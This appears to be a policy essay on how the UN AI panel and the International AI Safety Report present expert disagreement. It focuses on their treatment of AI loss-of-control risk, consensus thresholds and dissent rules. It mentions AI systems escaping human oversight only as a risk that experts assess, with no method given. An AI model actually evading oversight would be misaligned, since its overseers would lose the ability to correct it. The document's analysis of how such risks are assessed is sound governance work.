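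Co-chair Maria Ressa told reporters that the panel had been cautious and had included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National. The report's disclaimer describes "a broad consensus among its members" and states that no member is expected to endorse every point. It also describes their agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous". The panel doesn't define "broad", so a finding could have had three objectors or 15. The report contains no recorded votes, minority statements or confidence scale.

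It does set out rival views on some subjects. The United Nations text treats four disputed matters quite differently:

| Subject | What the panel reports |
|---|---|
| Economic growth | Forecasts ranging from under 1 per cent of extra productivity over ten years to a tenfold rise in output if machines do nearly all work |
| Jobs | A relative fall of about 15 per cent in employment among young American workers in exposed occupations, but almost no effect in Denmark |
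| Elections | Some experts link recent cases to AI-enabled interference, and others dispute this |
| Loss of control | The risk "grows significantly" as AI systems gain autonomy, and current oversight can't manage it adequately |

On the economy, the panel carries out its stated task. It explains that growth forecasts differ because economists make different assumptions about how quickly firms will adopt AI and whether new kinds of work will appear. It also cites a survey in which most of the disagreement was about how labour markets would absorb AI rather than whether AI would advance. On elections, it acknowledges both sides but doesn't say who is on each side or how many.

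The passage on loss of control gives no opposing view and no estimate of how likely the outcome is. It doesn't mention that LeCun expects people to have time to correct mistakes, or that superforecasters and safety researchers give very different probabilities. Loss of control is also missing from the panel's list of areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, although the list includes job losses and the use of AI to make biological weapons. The list only gives examples, so the omission doesn't prove that the panel considers the matter settled.

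Many sceptics could accept part of the passage. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that alignment is unsolved, and few people claim that today's oversight would contain a much more capable system. The camps disagree mainly about how likely such a system is to escape control and how much harm it would do. Ressa summed up the finding as "control is not guaranteed", which experts who put the risk at 0.1 per cent and experts who put it at 40 per cent could both accept. Unlike the IPCC, which in 2007 left an extreme outcome out of its range because it couldn't put a number on it, the UN panel included its extreme outcome without a number, so governments have to make their own estimates.

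### The International AI Safety Report

The other main assessment began with written rules about disagreement. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the rules for the first report, which appeared in two versions. The writers had to state clearly where experts agreed, and acknowledge where and why the wider expert community disagreed. If the advisory panel of government nominees could not settle a dispute, Bengio would decide as chair. Members who still objected to the near-final text could have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

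The interim version came out in May 2024. Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety* drew attention to its account of differing opinions on extreme risks, including loss of control. According to the interim version, some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it improbable but severe enough to deserve attention. Its writers said the dispute was hard to resolve because there was no agreed method for estimating the likelihood. Readers could learn the main positions and why they persisted, but not how many experts held each one.

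In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues tell policymakers to prepare for a risk whose "likelihood, nature, and timing remain uncertain". They write that current systems pose no immediate risk of this kind, and that there is too little evidence to determine whether today's abilities and tendencies would grow into one. These statements describe the evidence, whereas the 2024 passage described what experts believe.

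Both descriptions can be accurate, but a minister may draw different lessons from them. Some experts are confident that loss of control won't happen and others are confident that it will, but "uncertain" suggests that each expert is unsure. A minister who gets that impression may wait for more research, while one who knows the experts are divided would have more reason to ask why and to check which side the ministry's own advisers are on.

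The 2026 edition handles disagreement best in its chapter on jobs. Bengio and colleagues write that some economists expect modest effects while others expect wages and employment to fall sharply. They trace the difference partly to disagreement over whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people and whether new kinds of work will appear, so a reader can see which assumption to question. Bengio and colleagues could treat loss of control the same way, by setting out what each camp believes about AI systems' goals, the reliability of tests, and whether people could correct a system in time.

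The two assessments also differ in whose opinion they express. The *International AI Safety Report* summarizes research, and its contributors don't have to agree with its contents, not even Bengio, who has ultimate responsibility for it. The UN panel claims that its members broadly agree with its findings, so a government can fairly quote them as the view of most of the 40 members, but not of every member.

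### What critics want the UN panel to publish

Tucker and colleagues complain that the UN panel "smoothed" its differences into a broad consensus, when forty experts from many disciplines should be expected to disagree. The criticism is fair for the panel's treatment of loss of control but not for its treatment of the economy.

They want the panel to publish its threshold for declaring a consensus and its rules for handling minority positions. Where there is no consensus, it should present the competing views and the basis for each, and use graded language to show how strong the evidence is. They also ask for meeting summaries and records of the panel's deliberations.

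With a two-thirds threshold, a panel of 40 could announce a consensus over the objections of 13 members. The 90 per cent threshold that Saeri and colleagues used in their Delphi study would allow only four objectors.

Morse and colleagues had proposed voting rules before the panel existed. The main expert committee would approve the working groups' reports by a two-thirds majority but would need consensus for its own yearly report, which was meant to include all credible positions. Any government on the supervising council could add a dissenting footnote, much as countries attach reservations to treaties. Councils representing industry and civil society could also do so if their members were unanimous.

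Readers would learn more about the evidence from a footnote by a computer scientist on the panel than from one by a government, which would mostly reflect that government's politics. But the proposal doesn't give individual scientists the right to add footnotes. They would depend on their colleagues to judge their position "credible", and a committee from one camp might not accept it as such.

### The case against publishing dissent

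A government that doesn't want to act can use any published disagreement as an excuse. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how a handful of physicists helped delay rules on tobacco smoke and greenhouse gases by insisting that the science was unsettled. An official minority report would have given them a better platform. Disagreement about AI could also give a government an excuse to act. One that wanted to ban a foreign company's model, for example, could quote the expert body's most worried member.

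A report that sets rival views side by side can make a small minority look larger than it is, as a two-sided hearing can. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied how four leading American newspapers covered global warming between 1988 and 2002. Slightly more than half of the articles gave roughly equal attention to the views that people were causing it and that natural changes could explain it. The IPCC was publishing consensus reports throughout this period, so leaving dissent out of the official text didn't keep it out of the news. Dissenters can also claim that a panel suppressed them if it ignores their views.

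A panel can reduce the distortion by reporting how many members disagree and why. "Two of the 40 members disagree, for this reason" is harder to misuse than "some experts disagree". The panel could also print a dissent only if a minimum number of members, perhaps three, share it.

The objection is strongest where nearly all experts agree, as they might about whether a particular model helps amateurs make a pathogen. It is much weaker for loss of control, where there is no large majority for a few dissenters to obscure.

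Some members of the UN panel work for technology companies or live under governments that punish criticism, so naming dissenters might make them vote less honestly. But if their votes were secret, the public couldn't check whether all the dissenters had the same employer.

Members may also exaggerate to influence the result. If the member of the seven-person panel who estimated 40 per cent reported 90 per cent instead, the mean would rise from 10.7 to 17.8 per cent, while the median would stay at 3 per cent. A panel that publishes its range should therefore lead with the median and give the quartiles beside it. It should also collect estimates before members know which rule the government is considering, so that they find it harder to tell which answer would help their side.
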